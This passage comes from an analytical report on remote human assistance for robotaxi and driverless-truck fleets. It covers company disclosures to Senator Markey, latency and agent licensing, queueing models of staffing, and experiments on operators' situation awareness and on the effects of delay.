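In February, Waymo had about 43 vehicles per agent, more than twice as many as Cruise had in 2023. This comparison may overstate the difference in how much help their cars need. Waymo's 3,000 vehicles are its whole fleet, including cars on chargers, while Cruise's spokesperson referred to "driverless AVs", which may have meant only those in service.

Mileage is a better basis for comparison. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour averaged over the whole week. That is less than 8 mph for each of its 3,000 vehicles, so many of them must be parked or waiting at any moment. Assuming, for illustration, that the cars out driving average 15 mph, there are about 1,600 of them, or 23 per agent. By this measure, Waymo's ratio of cars to agents looks much closer to Cruise's.

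With 43 vehicles per agent, Waymo's fleet drives about 340 miles per agent each hour. If its cars requested help as often as Cruise's did, every four to five miles, each agent would receive 68 to 85 requests an hour, or one every 42 to 53 seconds, without allowing for breaks or the evening rush. At one request every 50 miles, each agent would receive about seven an hour. The number of vehicles per agent therefore doesn't show how many requests each agent handles.

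The length of the requests matters too. Sixty-eight ten-second requests an hour and seven 100-second requests an hour both take between 11 and 12 minutes of work, but they carry different risks. Agents who confirm many simple questions in a row may begin to approve them out of habit, and a request that takes minutes, such as guiding a car around a crash scene, may keep the next car waiting.

Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially and that it expects them to keep falling. It tracks the rate by city and time of day to plan its staffing but has not published it. It argues that the raw count would mislead outsiders because most requests never need an agent's answer. Vogt made the same fair point about Cruise. For the same reason, a published request rate would not reveal the agents' workload unless the company also said how many requests they answered.

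The number of rides can change the workload of remote staff without much change in the number of vehicles per agent. Herger estimates that Waymo's fleet provided around four million rides a month by September, assuming that cars elsewhere are as busy as those in the San Francisco Bay Area. If that is right, rides had more than doubled since February, while the fleet had grown by about a quarter. A regulator who tracked only vehicles per agent would have missed most of the growth in driving and any growth in requests that came with it.

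### Authority, location and latency

The seven companies give their remote staff different powers. The table combines what they wrote in their letters to Senator Edward J. Markey with latency figures that some of them supplied later, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the inquiry.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|---|
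| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths; a 2 mph prompt exists but had seen use only in training | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car, reboot its systems; as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess a scene, suggest a path | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst |
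| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices or approve the vehicle's own | Ann Arbor, Michigan | Usually 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | US centres | 200 ms |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, direct the vehicle to move or stop | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Aurora | Give information or advice to driverless trucks | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given |

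Tesla differs from the other companies because its remote staff may drive the car. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the ADS has to grant them access. They can also command the car to make short, slow moves forwards or backwards, which the letter lists separately from direct control. At 10 mph, a car covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit a bollard that the car still seemed to be clear of on the screen. Latency therefore matters most for Tesla, but the company gave no figure for it. Tesla says the car checks the connection quality before it accepts a command, but doesn't say what quality it requires.

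Senator Markey's office objects that latency varies widely between companies and that each has in effect set its own safety threshold. No federal standard sets a limit, as the office says, but the variation is partly due to companies reporting different measures. Waymo gave a median, May Mobility a usual range and a worst case, Zoox a worst case, and Motional a separate figure for each direction, so the figures cannot be ranked against one another. The office had asked for worst-case values as well as averages, but Waymo answered with medians, which half of all messages exceed.

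The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous in remote driving, but acknowledges that no research has identified what delay would be dangerous in remote assistance. Transmission accounted for little of the delay in the furniture van example, and moving the agent from a US centre to the Philippines would add only about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. The more useful figure would be how old the agent's information is when the car acts on it, in the slowest 1% of cases. Waymo says only that the average time from request to reply is "a matter of seconds".

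Waymo and the office also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters much more than physical distance, since its two American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's own figures undermine this argument, because latency is two-thirds higher for overseas agents. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal between the Philippines and California, some 11,000 kilometres apart, needs at least 55 milliseconds. Distance therefore accounts for perhaps half of the extra 100 milliseconds, and the network for the rest.

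### Who the agents are

The office also argues that the Philippine driving licence Waymo requires of its agents in the Philippines is no substitute for a US one, because the rules of the road differ. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with a substantial share of agents who lack a US licence. Motional has a few who could not obtain one because of a physical disability.

A driving licence is a weak test for this job because it doesn't show that someone can tell from a video which lane a row of cones closes. Waymo trains its overseas agents in local road rules, certifies every agent for each type of request and repeats the certification every six months. Its American agents also advise cars in states that did not license them. Still, an agent who doesn't know a local rule can confidently give a wrong answer, and training helps only with the rules it covers. Comparing the error rates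 of overseas and American agents on the same types of request would go a long way towards showing whether it matters where an agent is licensed. Waymo audits its agents' answers, so it could probably calculate these rates.

Working conditions differ at least as much as licences. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. The example shifts Waymo gives last nine hours, and one starts at 9 p.m. Waymo's agents can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to others. No federal standard covers these conditions, but IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that California will require stronger operator support from 2028.

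The companies also treat mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires remedial training before the agent returns. Aurora investigates the cause of an error, may change the software or the procedure as a result, and promises not to punish staff who report safety concerns. In the control structure, an agent's report of a near miss is feedback to managers and engineers. An agent who expects to lose certification may be less willing to report a near miss, or more likely to answer "no" when in doubt. Waymo logs every interaction and checks a sample, which gives it some protection against unreported problems. But a log of clicks may not show that a question was badly worded, which the agent who misunderstood it could report.

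### What the companies withheld

All seven companies declined to disclose how often agents help their vehicles. The senator had asked how often sessions occur and what share of them involve human input that changes the vehicle's driving plan. He had also asked for a description of every crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed, and for internal policies such as limits on vehicles per agent.

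Waymo says releasing the details would show competitors how its engineering is progressing and how it plans to expand, and would also pose a risk to national security. Tesla cites trade secrets. Nuro says a detailed public answer could also expose weaknesses to attackers and compromise privacy. May Mobility says companies do not measure sessions in a standard way, so the numbers are not comparable and could mislead.

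May Mobility's point about comparability has some merit, as the confusion over Cruise's figures showed. But a company could largely address it by defining its terms and publishing separate counts of requests sent, requests an agent answered, and answers that changed what the vehicle did. Waymo's complaint that raw requests mean little applies only to the first of the senator's two numbers.

The concern about competitors is harder to assess from outside. A rival might learn something from a breakdown by city and type of road, but it is less clear what it would gain from one national rate per thousand miles, and Cruise gave a comparable figure in 2023. Waymo's position on staffing is also a little odd, because it lists operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in the same letter where it gives its fleet size and the number of agents on duty, from which the average ratio can be calculated.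 Waymo presumably means the ratios it plans with, which could differ by city and hour. A safety analyst would learn much more from those than from the average.

Companies could still share the data with a regulator in confidence, despite these reasons. Waymo objected to putting the data in a letter that might become public without legal protection, Aurora offered a private briefing, and Tesla proposed to discuss other channels. A regulator with the power to demand the figures and keep them secret could take up those offers, though the public would then have to trust its judgement.

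Some of the figures companies volunteered are less informative than they seem. Motional wrote that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that the share has since fallen to about 6%. It presents this as a sign that its ADS has improved at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. That may be true, but Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions. The share would also fall if requests about obstacles stayed constant while other requests increased.

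Motional also gave the plainest answer about accidents, saying that remote assistance had not caused or contributed to any crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Those vehicles typically operate with a person on board to supervise, according to the senator's office, so the record is weaker evidence about driverless service. Zoox and May Mobility pointed to the crash reports they file with the federal road safety regulator. These reports are a poor substitute for what the senator requested, because they may omit a near miss caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks, Tesla did not answer the question, and Waymo treated the details as confidential.

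The office concludes that the companies' silence raises doubts about how autonomous their vehicles are. Its claim that the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" goes beyond its evidence, although the office makes the claim conditional on agents helping frequently. No one outside the companies can tell whether that condition holds without knowing how often agents help.

### The "advice, not control" argument

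The companies' main defence is that these details matter less than the senator supposes, because agents only advise and the ADS rejects any unsafe suggestion. Zoox makes this argument most directly, saying that even if an agent's picture is out of date, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

Waymo supports the argument with a video from its 2024 explainer. An agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to cross its path. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent again proposes that it merge, and it does. Waymo chose the example, so the video can't show how often such checks work, but it does show the car checking an agent's suggestion before acting on it, which the argument depends on.

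The companies stress that their agents respond only when the vehicle requests help and have no steering wheel or pedals, but neither feature by itself makes the work remote assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* points out that remote driving can also begin with a request from the vehicle. It rejects workplace design as a criterion and bases the distinction on how the person and the vehicle share the processing of information. By that standard, the companies other than Tesla have a good case for calling the work remote assistance, since their software works out and executes the movement even when a person suggests it.

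A person can control a vehicle without driving it. In STPA, advice can be a control action even if the receiver has the right to refuse it. A pilot may refuse an instruction from air traffic control that would endanger the aircraft, but an analysis of collisions would still include air traffic controllers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejects a senator's comparison of remote staff to aircraft dispatchers because dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish. Dispatchers do watch more closely, but that doesn't determine whether remote staff's messages change what the vehicle does.

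One practical way to tell whether a remote agent's message controls the car is to consider what the car would have done without it. If the ADS resolves the problem before the agent replies, the reply has no effect and the exchange is closer to an unused backup. Waymo says most of its requests end this way. If the car waits for a "yes" before moving, the "yes" is a control action. Approval from a May Mobility agent is an especially clear example because it can lift a limit that the ADS would otherwise have kept.

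The outcome then depends on how well the ADS rejects bad advice, which probably varies with the type of mistake. Its sensors are designed to detect physical objects, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. The ADS is less able to catch a mistake about what a scene means, as with the cones at the roadworks. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points to SAE's definition of remote assistance as helping a vehicle continue when its ADS meets a situation "it cannot manage", and argues that such a situation could lead to unreasonable risk.

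Waymo describes a broader practice than that definition covers. Its ADS may also request more context when it could confidently proceed on its own. In those cases, the ADS can compare the agent's answer with its own assessment, which gives it a sound basis for rejecting a bad answer. When the ADS cannot interpret the scene, it may have no assessment of its own to compare. A company that reported how often its vehicles reject advice would need to separate these two kinds of request, because readers could infer little about the hard questions from a high rejection rate on the easy ones.

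The senator's office bases its objection on one case, in which federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after an agent had given the car incorrect information. The case shows that the ADS does not reject all bad advice, but not how often it accepts such advice. The office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence played a part, but offers no evidence that either did.

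The companies and Senator Markey's office also disagree about what happens when the connection fails. Several companies say their vehicles will then pull over or stop safely, and Aurora says that a missing reply should not affect a truck's safety. Markey's office reads this fallback as an admission that the vehicles depend on timely help. They do need help to continue some trips, but that does not mean they need it to avoid a crash. The office also notes, however, that the fallback depends on a vehicle being able to reach a safe spot without guidance. A car that cannot tell which lanes are open may have trouble finding one.

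Treating advice as a control action affects design. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that developers must formalise guidance so that a vehicle can interpret it safely and without ambiguity, which would address cases where an agent answers a different question from the one the car sent. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands. The company mentions this under cybersecurity, but the same control could stop a car from acting on an old answer, provided that the time limit runs from when the agent begins to look.

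The companies' precautions suggest that advice from remote agents can put people in danger, contrary to their slogan. Waymo randomly tests 45% of its agents for drugs and alcohol every three months, and in 2025 it had an outside firm audit the whole programme. Concern for its reputation may explain some of this, but probably not all of it.

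## Models of how many vehicles an agent can support

Robotaxi companies face a staffing problem that call centres have long had. Requests arrive at random, each takes time to handle, and companies want to avoid both long waits and idle staff. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the number of staff needed. For a robotaxi fleet, the calculation requires knowing how often vehicles request help and how long an agent spends on each request, figures that companies have mostly not disclosed.

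### A support centre as a queue

Suppose that 400 robotaxis are in service, each requests help about every 33 minutes, and an agent takes one minute on average to handle a request. The arrival rate is then about 12 requests a minute. Multiplying it by the average handling time gives the offered load, the number of agents the work would keep busy if no request had to wait. Here the offered load is about 12 agents, or 3% of the number of cars, because each car needs help about 3% of the time.

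With 20 agents on duty, utilisation is 12 divided by 20, so the average agent is busy 60% of the time. These numbers are assumptions, but they are close to Cruise's figures from 2023.

Even at 60% utilisation, more than 20 cars will sometimes need help at once. The Erlang C formula, which dates from 1917, gives the chance that a request has to wait. For an offered load *a* and *m* agents, it is:

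$$P(\text{wait}) = \frac{\dfrac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^m}{m!}\cdot\dfrac{m}{m-a}}$$

The sum covers cases when at least one agent is free, and the other term covers cases when all are busy, however long the queue. With a load of 3 and five agents, the sum is 16.4 and the other term is 5.1, so the chance of waiting is 5.1 out of 21.4, or about 24%. For requests that do wait, the average delay is the handling time divided by the difference between the number of agents and the load.

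| Cars in service | Agents | Offered load | Utilisation | Requests that wait | Average wait of those | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 2.4% | 7.5 seconds | 0.04% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 24% | 30 seconds | 9% |
| 400, busiest hour | 20 | 17.6 | 88% | 47% | 25 seconds | 14% |
| 400, need doubled | 20 | 24 | Over 100% | The queue grows | – | – |

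The first two fleets both have 20 vehicles per agent, but a request is ten times as likely to wait in the smaller one. In a large fleet, a quiet spell among some cars usually offsets a busy one among others, but five agents can all be occupied by chance several times an hour. To bring the chance of waiting below 2.4%, the fleet of 100 would need eight agents, or 12.5 vehicles per agent. A company that opens in a new city with its own small support centre therefore needs fewer vehicles per agent than one that shares agents between cities, as Waymo does.

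The third row shows the effect of the time of day. In *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), a paper on staffing remote support, the busiest hour accounts for 6.1% of a day's taxi miles in New York, compared with 4.2% if miles were spread evenly. If the load of 12 is a daily average and requests are proportional to mileage, the load in the busiest hour is 17.6. This increase of less than half raises the share of requests that wait from 2.4% to 47%.

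If cars need help 6% of the time, the load of 24 exceeds the 20 agents and the formula no longer applies. The queue grows because requests arrive at 24 a minute and agents clear only 20. It stops growing when so many cars are waiting that the rest send no more than 20 requests a minute. If each moving car makes a request about every 17 minutes, that happens with roughly 47 cars in the queue, each waiting a little over two minutes. The queue stays that long until demand falls.

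Waymo's disclosed ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent can work only if the average vehicle, including those that are charging, takes up less than 2.3% of an agent's time. The real limit is lower because the Event Response Team is a separate, smaller pool of agents, and a smaller pool needs proportionally more spare capacity.

### When requests arrive together

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption can fail, as *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) explains with the example of a fallen tree. The first car to reach the tree requests help, and the cars behind it request help for the same reason at almost the same time.

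They estimated how many more remote staff such clustering would require. If the variance in demand is four times what independent requests would produce, the number needed at peak time rises from 103 to 122 (18%) in New York and from 13 to 18 (38%) in Buffalo, a much smaller city, so clustering also affects small pools more.

Unlike a tree blocking one street, a power cut can darken traffic lights across a whole district, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Suppose 100 of the 400 cars stop at dark junctions in the same minute and all request help. Twelve of the 20 agents are already busy with ordinary requests, which keep coming, so the centre can reduce the backlog by only eight requests a minute. Clearing the backlog takes more than 12 minutes, and the last of the 100 cars waits nearly five minutes.

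Daw and colleagues modelled the staffing needed when requests arrive in batches. They considered a system in which a single car sends many tasks at once. Its software would simulate what might happen in the next few seconds, and several people would each judge one simulated scene, so that the car already had an answer when it got there. The mathematics is much the same when the batch comes from many cars. Doubling the size of the batches doubles the staff needed, but doubling their frequency requires less than twice the staff. In their model, Los Angeles, with 2.1 times the mileage of Minneapolis, needs 1.8 times the staff. A large pool therefore needs proportionally fewer staff to handle frequent small batches, but has no such advantage with a single large batch.

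#### Blocked cars that cause more requests

A robotaxi waiting for help can also create more work for agents. If it blocks the only open lane, the next robotaxi cannot pass and requests a path around it. Others turn onto side streets and meet there. The scenes become more crowded and harder to judge, so agents take longer to handle each request.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each stationary car causes one extra request from the rest of the fleet every ten minutes, after subtracting the requests it would have made itself. This rate is invented, and the real one would depend on street width and how close together the cars are. On an ordinary day, about 13 cars are stationary at any moment, and the extra requests keep roughly one more agent busy. With 80 stationary cars, 20 getting help and 60 in the queue, there are eight extra requests a minute, which brings the usual 12 to 20, the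 most the agents can handle.

Beyond that point, the queue keeps growing even if the original cause disappears. The 100 cars at the dark junctions would push the fleet past it immediately. Even after the power was restored, the company would have to reduce the number of cars making requests or bring in more people before the streets could clear.

Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, modeled a terrorist attack that suddenly puts an extra million vehicles on the road at the busiest hour, in a United States where every vehicle is automated. In the model, 57% of requests on the night shift then have to wait, for an average of eight seconds, and 16% on the day shift wait, for less than a second.

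This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the test assumes that each vehicle requests help no more often than on a normal day. The million vehicles add less than 6% to the night's traffic, and even that leaves almost no operators free. If the attack also doubled how often each vehicle needed help, nearly twice as many operators would be needed as are on shift. The test also pools every operator in the country, whereas a real company would have only its own.

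### Four remedies compared

The table applies four remedies to the 100 cars at dark junctions. It leaves out the extra requests from blocked cars, so it understates the times.

| Remedy | What changes | Time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 requests, 20 agents | 12.5 minutes |
| Spare staff | 40 agents on duty | 3.6 minutes |
| Fewer requests | The ADS handles half of the junctions itself | 6 minutes |
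| Grouped answers | One answer serves four cars at the same junction | 3 minutes |
| Early withdrawal | Half of the fleet is already off the road | 3.6 minutes |

Spare staff help with ordinary fluctuations. With 25 agents instead of 20, fewer than 0.1% of requests would wait on a normal day. Staffing for a rare surge is expensive, because 40 agents would be busy only 30% of the time on normal days. Agents on call at home would cost less, but they might log in after the queue had started to grow on its own.

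Reducing the number of requests costs nothing in wages and also helps on ordinary days. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) argue for this mathematically in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*. In their model, automated cars merge onto a one-lane highway, and a remote supervisor takes control only when the merging car and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within the next few seconds. If the automated cars already on the highway share their plans and adjust their driving to let the merging car in, the number of supervisors needed falls by orders of magnitude. The number of supervisors per car also falls as automated cars become more common, because more of the surrounding traffic cooperates.

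The model concerns remote driving on a simplified road, so its numbers do not carry over to a robotaxi at a dark junction, but its general lesson that preventing requests works better than adding supervisors probably does. However, engineers can only prevent requests in situations they have foreseen, and a surge often comes from one they have not. An overconfident ADS would also shorten the queue by making fewer requests, but it would drive worse.

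Grouped answers are the quickest remedy in the example, but an agent who wrongly says that a lane is open then endangers four cars instead of one. The method suits facts that stay true for a while and apply to every car, such as "the lights at this junction are out". It is dangerous for "you may go now", which may be true for the first car but false for the one behind it.

Withdrawing cars early is the best protection against surprises because it works whatever the cause of the trouble. It reduces both the surge in requests for help and the ordinary load. But a car already waiting for help cannot drive itself to a depot, so managers have to act on a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in similar requests from one district. They won't yet know how serious the problem is, so they will sometimes withdraw cars unnecessarily. The cars also need somewhere to go, and those with passengers have to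 finish their trips or find a safe place to stop.

### Published estimates

Hampshire et al. and Goodall each estimated how many agents a country full of automated vehicles would need. Both assumed the handling times and took their request rates from reports that companies filed in California on disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the system switched itself off.

Hampshire and colleagues assumed that a tenth of American vehicles are driverless, that each needs help once per 11,000 miles, and that helping takes ten minutes. They required that all remote operators be busy for no more than one request in 1,000. Under these conditions, New York would need 103 operators at peak time. Daw and colleagues give the area's total number of vehicles as 9.33 million, so there would be about 9,000 driverless vehicles per operator, most of them parked.

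Their best-known result, that one remote driver could replace 14,840 human drivers, is hard to reconcile with their figures for New York. People there drive 93.5 billion miles a year, and a tenth of those miles would be driverless. Each of the 103 operators would support 91 million miles a year, as many as about 6,700 average drivers cover.

The ten-minute handling time matters as much as the request rate. Under the rule given earlier, keeping the average wait of delayed requests to 20 seconds would require 30 more agents than the load in a city of any size, because ten minutes is 30 times 20 seconds. Buffalo would need 35 agents instead of 13.

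Goodall tried a wide range of inputs, which makes his paper the more useful of the two. If each vehicle made one request per 397 hours, which was Waymo's disengagement rate for 2018, and each request took five minutes, the whole country would need 19,072 operators working in shifts, or one on duty for about every 4,500 moving vehicles. With the same inputs, Uber's worldwide traffic would need 208 operators, or one on duty for about every 2,600 moving vehicles, because the pool is smaller. If each vehicle made a request every hour and each request took ten minutes, an operator could support only six vehicles.

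He also found that cutting the permitted failure rate from one in 100 to one in a billion required only 6.3% more operators. The increase is this small because the pool is very large. In the fleet of 400 cars, even the smaller change from 2.4% of requests waiting to less than 0.1% takes a quarter more agents.

Some researchers have modelled remote drivers, who stay with a vehicle for the whole trip. Yang (2023), in *Essays on On-Demand Transportation Services*, analysed a taxi service with fewer remote drivers than vehicles, joint work later published as Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), *Human in the Loop Automation*. When vehicles are plentiful, a large service can cut its drivers to half the number of vehicles or fewer while turning away almost no additional customers. When vehicles are scarce, removing some drivers can even increase the number of customers served. With a driver for every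 vehicle, almost all the vehicles are in use, and the nearest free one may be far away. With fewer drivers, some vehicles are always idle around the city, so pick-up trips are shorter and each driver completes more rides.

Madadi, Nadi and colleagues (2026), in *An Agent-Based discrete event simulation of teleoperated driving in freight Transport*, simulated remotely driven trucks in the Dutch province of South Holland. The trucks' tours come from a model calibrated on Dutch trucks' trip records, so demand is better grounded here than in the other studies in this group. An average tour lasts 7.4 hours, and the truck is moving for about half of that, so one operator per two trucks roughly matches the load. In the simulation, with a nine-hour shift, there is almost no delay at 0.6 operators per truck. At 0.5, the trucks wait 4 to 10 minutes on average, and at 0.3, each wait averages 85 minutes.

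The time an operator needs to take over a truck and the length of the break after each drive are assumptions. Extending the short break from 10 to 15 minutes nearly doubles the average time in the queue, from 3.6 to 6.7 minutes. A company that calculates its staffing without breaks will therefore be tempted to shorten them when the queue grows.

| Study | What remote staff do | Demand and its source | Time per request | Vehicles per person on duty |
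|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hampshire and colleagues | Advise a tenth of New York's vehicles | One request per 11,000 miles, from company reports | 10 minutes, assumed | About 9,000, mostly parked |
| Goodall | Take over any US vehicle on request | One per 397 hours, from company reports | 1, 5 or 10 minutes, assumed | 21,000, 4,500 or 2,300 in motion |
| Goodall | The same | One per hour, assumed | 1, 5 or 10 minutes, assumed | 60, 12 or 6 in motion |
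| Yang | Drive taxis | Mathematical model, tested on New York taxi data | Whole trip | 2 or more if vehicles are plentiful |
| Madadi and colleagues | Drive trucks | Simulated tours, calibrated on Dutch records | Whole trip, plus assumed takeover and rest | 1.7 without delay, 2 with short waits |

### Measured and assumed inputs

The estimates in the thousands use measured disengagement rates in place of the rate at which driverless cars would ask for remote help. Disengagement reports leave out the questions a driverless car would have sent to a remote agent, many of which the test driver would have settled without a thought. Goodall acknowledges this and uses the disengagement rate for lack of a better one.

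Cruise reported one disengagement per 5,205 miles in 2018, but in 2023 its driverless cars opened a remote session every four to five miles, more than 1,000 times as often. The two figures come from different years and conditions, and many sessions closed without human help. Cruise's cars had a session open 2 to 4% of the time. If agents were occupied for all of that time, a pool of any size could support at most 25 to 50 cars per agent. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) still repeats the estimate of 19,072 operators, which is based on the 2018 rate. A current request rate would improve such estimates more than a better formula would.

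There is even less evidence for the handling times. The models of remote help on request assume one, five or ten minutes, and within that range the number of vehicles per agent changes by a factor of about ten. They also assume that agents work equally fast and well however busy they are, and Erlang's formula does not account for whether an agent's answer is correct. *What is worse than a back seat driver*, a paper on remote operation from Coventry University, questions commercial plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. It argues that divided attention and delayed video leave operators less aware of each situation and less able to act in time.

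In most of the models, each agent also handles one request at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways to guide vehicles remotely through roadworks. Its test operators receive requests in parallel and have a second screen for watching another vehicle's front camera. If an agent can start on a second car while the first one carries out its instructions, the same staff can support more vehicles. But switching between scenes takes time, and an agent who returns to the first car may rely on memory of a street that has since changed.

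## Experiments on people who assist or drive vehicles remotely

Staffing models take the time per request as given and assume that every answer is correct. Laboratory experiments can test both assumptions by showing volunteers the camera views from a simulated vehicle and recording how quickly and how well they respond. Much of this research concerns remote driving, and its results do not necessarily apply to agents who only give advice.

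### How long it takes to understand a scene

A driver who has just overtaken a cyclist expects her to catch up at the next red light. A remote agent who opens a request at that light did not see the car overtake her and must work out the scene from the screens. Psychologists call this understanding of a scene "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's 1995 model divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An agent who has not noticed the cyclist cannot predict that she will catch up.

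Many measurements of how long people take to understand a traffic scene come from research on drivers who retake control inside an automated car. Lu (2016) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their placement of the other cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A remote agent who answers after a quick look therefore probably knows where other vehicles are better than how fast they are moving. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimated that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a review of such studies, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds.

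The most detailed timings for remote assistance come from the German Aerospace Center. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with engineering degrees, because German law requires a technical qualification for the job. The participants sat at a desk with seven screens and helped a simulated shuttle bus with three problems. When the bus stopped at a puddle that reflected the surrounding buildings, they cleared it to continue. When a parked vehicle blocked the lane, they set waypoints that led the bus round it through the oncoming lane. When the road was closed, they chose a new route from several suggestions.

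Some trials added a memory task to imitate the other demands of a control room. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit (the easy version) or the one before that (the hard version).

| Problem | Time to accept the request | Time to resolve it, no memory task | With the easy version | With the hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle: give clearance | 7.1 s | 33.4 s | 29.4 s | 34.0 s |
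| Parked vehicle: set waypoints | 7.6 s | 50.8 s | 47.2 s | 54.3 s |
| Road closure: choose a route | 6.4 s | 46.3 s | 45.3 s | 54.1 s |

*The times to accept a request are those without a memory task.*

Without the memory task, participants took between 40 seconds and a minute to accept and resolve a request. This supports the staffing models' shortest handling time, one minute, over the five or ten minutes they also use, at least for routine problems that participants had just practised. Waymo says its agents answer within seconds. Practice, a simpler screen and the many easy questions in Waymo's average may explain the difference.

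The 33 seconds for the puddle is surprisingly long, given that the right answer was simply to go. Part of that time must have gone into working the interface, and by the time an agent finishes doing that, their first look at the pavement can be out of date, as in the furniture van example.

Participants took about seven seconds longer to do the work with the hard memory task than with the easy one. Neither time differed significantly from the time with no memory task, but the order of the trials may have hidden a difference. Everyone did the trials without a memory task first, so they had more practice by the time the memory tasks began.

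The experiment also recorded how quickly participants answered, but not whether their answers were right. Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants understood the scenes well enough, but they base this on participants' ratings of their own awareness, and someone who has overlooked a pedestrian cannot report it. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) had ten people watch eight driving videos and, when each one stopped, describe what was happening and what could happen next. Such a description would show if someone had overlooked a pedestrian, though ten people are too few to give an error rate.

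### How delay affects remote driving

Senator Markey's office cited 300 milliseconds as a delay that can make remote driving dangerous. That figure, the best known in this debate, comes from *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), which reports an experiment in which 28 people remotely drove a simulated vehicle in different scenarios. The researchers measured driving performance and perceived workload. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make people drive worse, and participants lost confidence in remote driving over the course of the study. A fluctuating delay did not consistently make their driving worse.

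The office's interpretation goes somewhat beyond the experiment's results. Worse driving in a simulator is a warning sign, but it does not establish a crash rate or show that a delay just under 300 milliseconds is safe. The study also did not test people advising a vehicle that was driving itself. The companies' figures are hard to compare with the 300 milliseconds because most of them cover only one direction, whereas a remote driver sees the effect of turning the wheel only after the command has reached the car and the video has come back.

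More recent work on small robots points to a similar range. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a mobile robot first showed a statistically significant drop in speed when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and they also became less accurate. They did not slow down significantly further between 400 and 500 milliseconds, which the paper interprets as a sign that more caution could no longer offset the delay. The delay at which a difference becomes statistically significant depends partly on the number of participants, so a delay of 200 milliseconds may still do some harm.

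A limit on delay is of little use without a limit on speed, because a faster car travels further during the same delay. In 300 milliseconds, a car covers 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but only 0.8 metres at 10 km/h. The vehicle can also add to the delay from the network. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes tests with a real vehicle in which the wheels could take up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, largely because of the vehicle's own steering system. The researchers judged the vehicle safe to drive remotely only below 20 km/h, the speed at which it covers 4.2 metres in that time. This is an engineering judgement based on about four minutes of driving data, but it shows why a faster mobile connection may not be enough.

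Engineers can also try to compensate for delay with software that predicts the driver's intended path from the delayed commands and guides the vehicle along it. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) tested such a method on nine people with an average age of 22. It excluded runs in which the vehicle left the road for five seconds, rolled over or averaged less than 18 km/h. These exclusions make sense for comparing steering methods, but the excluded runs are the most relevant to safety. The speed rule can also exclude runs in which drivers slowed down, as people naturally do to cope with delay.

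*Operating in the Unknown* (2025) is more encouraging. It examines remote operators' attitudes in simulator experiments with latency, rates their performance as "good enough" and calls for studies in real traffic. For now, the evidence fits the narrow use that Tesla describes, in which a person slowly moves a stationary car out of a bad spot. It gives much less support to taking over a car at city speed. In a 2021 report cited in *Introducing ROADS*, Mary Cummings and colleagues similarly considered a remote takeover at high speed within seconds unsafe, which leaves only vehicles travelling below 10 mph or already stopped at the roadside.

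### Delay and poor visibility in remote assistance

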